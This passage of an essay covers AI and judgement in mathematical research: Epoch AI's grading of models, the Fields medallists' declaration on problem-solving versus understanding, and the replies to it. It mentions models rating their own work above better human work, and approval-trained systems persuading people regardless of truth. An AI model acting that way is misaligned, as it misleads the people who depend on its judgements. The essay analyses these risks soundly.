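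Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, doubts that models can do this reliably. The summary of a podcast in *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) lists intuition, theory-building and identifying the right questions among the things models still struggle with. The podcast came out in September, before the November proof, but that proof answered an old question, so it doesn't contradict him on this point.

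In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested a more ordinary kind of research judgement. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last weakness is closely related to judging what matters. A report can be entirely true and still make the finding that should change the reader's mind hard to find. Programs can check many of the report's statements, but deciding which one belongs in the first paragraph requires some idea of what the reader believes and needs to know.

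The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. A person editing a model's report can correct for this bias, but in an automated research system where the model picks which results to build on, it could affect every later step, because the system would keep its own weaker version and discard the better one.

The grading used one organisation's standard, and Epoch AI's employees have had time to learn what the organisation likes, so some of the gap may reflect house style. But house style can't easily explain the difference between the two leading models. They roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in the hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, so the grading measured something that the benchmarks missed.

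Epoch AI had also chosen the tasks, so the models had to decide what was important within a project, but never whether the project was worth doing. Programs such as AM and OMNI did choose among possible tasks, but they used measures of interest that came from people. There is therefore little good evidence on whether today's models can choose a research programme. The best argument about it in 2026 came from mathematicians who disagreed about the purpose of such a programme.

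### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted it on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goals of conceptual understanding and insight.

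Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Famous problems serve as landmarks. Solving one used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas.
2. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.
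4. A solution may therefore no longer bring the understanding that made the problem worth solving, and a flood of "true/false" statements could even get in its way.

In machine learning terms, solving famous problems is a proxy reward that tracked the real goal as long as people did the solving. Gold and experience points were the same kind of reward in Dota 2.

A result from July gives the medallists some support. Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports a similar point about the result from Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University.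 He said nobody would be satisfied if Moses came down the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured", because "you want to learn something from the answer".

The Riemann hypothesis, too, was proved before people had worked out how to explain why it is true. Two days after the proof's release, when Lean had already certified the whole argument, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates, then reduces the inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright.

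This may be temporary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof more than 200 times shorter. AI may be as useful for simplifying proofs as for finding them, and the medallists say it could speed up real understanding.

### Replies to the medallists

Another Fields medallist, Gowers (2026), replied in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve, and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The gaps between successive cubes are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, and the gaps between those gaps are 6, 12, 18. He never found a proof, so a reward for solving the problem would have been zero, but the attempt helped him understand such sequences much better when he later studied them.

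But Gowers thinks understanding is the primary goal for only some mathematicians, who he says lie along a spectrum. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others study problems mainly to understand the mathematics better. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

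If he is right, there is no single expert view for an AI to match. A model trained on the medallists' preferences would rank results differently from one trained on keen problem-solvers' preferences, even though each could match its own experts' rankings perfectly.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in one of the two responses that Proofs and Prompts published. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. On this view, building on a machine's verified proof would continue an existing practice. He also thinks it would be a discovery to learn that famous problems are easy for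 machines.

Nguyen works for one of the companies that the declaration criticises, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Its comparison with existing practice is weaker, because a mathematician who uses a theorem without fully understanding it can usually ask someone who does, and for a new machine proof there may be no such person.

Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they criticise their own profession too little. He says it is strange for mathematicians to blame machines for producing output efficiently when the profession has rewarded output for decades. That criticism is fair, and it slightly strengthens the medallists' case about the proxy, since it suggests that counting theorems was already a poor measure when people wrote them all.

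A mathematician also suggests, in a Boston Review essay, that colleagues use the word "understanding" because admitting that they are paid to play wouldn't sound serious. In that year's grant proposals from the essayist's department, nine out of ten abstracts contained the word "understand". If the word applies to nearly everything mathematicians do, it is little help in ranking their results.

Litt does not dispute the danger the medallists describe, but is more hopeful. *The End of Mathematics* (2026) imagines, as a warning rather than a forecast, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and output explodes, but progress stalls because of how institutions work. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt argues that human understanding can grow deeper even as interesting mathematics comes to depend on it less. The declaration ties the health of mathematics to mathematicians'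 role in producing it, and Litt's argument would separate the two.

### Could an AI be right when people disagree?

Suppose an AI concludes that some neglected part of algebra matters more than the remaining famous problems, and mathematicians disagree with each other about this. Whether anyone could tell if the AI was right depends on what exactly they disagree about.

The AI and a panel of mathematicians may disagree about what the neglected work will lead to. To test who is right, each could rank 100 new theorems by how often they expect later proofs to use them. The rankings could be sealed and compared with the record ten years later. If the AI's ranking were closer, it would have been right where the experts disagreed, and nobody would have to take its reasoning on trust. The long wait is the easier part of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap.

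However, somebody still has to decide what counts as use. If machines write most of the proofs by then, a theorem might appear in a million proofs without ever being mentioned in a lecture. Nguyen might well call that theorem valuable, while many of the medallists would want to know what anyone had learned from it. The sealed rankings can't show which of them is right.

A shorter proof can be harder for people to read, so the length of the shortest proof is difficult to use as an automatic measure of understanding. Among the new versions of the Riemann proof, Sernau's compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the edition meant to be readable has about 300,000, though both prove the same five theorems. A program that rewarded brevity would rank the compact edition higher, even though it is harder to read.

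The mathematicians may instead disagree about what mathematics is for. If Gowers is right that neither temperament is mistaken, there may be no correct answer for an AI to find. It could tell the problem-solvers which results would help them solve problems, and the others which would help them understand, but it couldn't show that one group should adopt the other's aims.

The declaration leaves an AI more room to disagree with experts, because it names a primary goal. An AI could be right, against most living mathematicians, that an unfashionable idea would bring more understanding. It could demonstrate this by teaching the idea to students, who could then explain things that other students couldn't. The experts would have been wrong, but a human standard would still have determined who was right. The standard claim is most plausible in this form, which requires only that human experts are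 judging the value of research to people, whether or not they judge it well.

An AI might also hold that people have the wrong goal. Nguyen appeals to Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone understands them. If facts about importance existed in the same way, an AI could know them even when everyone else was mistaken, and the standard claim would be false. But a statement's truth can be independent of people even if its importance is not, as with the infinitely many true sums that nobody will ever have a reason to write down.

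Even if such facts exist, people could recognise the AI's insight only by finding its reasons convincing. A system trained on approval might be good at convincing people whether or not it was right, as the GPT-4o update suggests on a small scale. Consulting more AI systems would be a limited safeguard. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising mathematical argument. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. A proof checker can eventually expose a shared error in mathematics, but it can't check which theorems matter, and several models might agree about that simply because they learned from much the same human writing.

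A better safeguard would be to give the AI's argument to the mathematicians most inclined to reject it, let them work on the neglected problems for a year or two, and then ask them again whether they agree with it. Some might still change their minds for bad reasons, but they would have had time to see where the work led. Mathematicians have always decided in roughly this way whether to share a colleague's enthusiasm.
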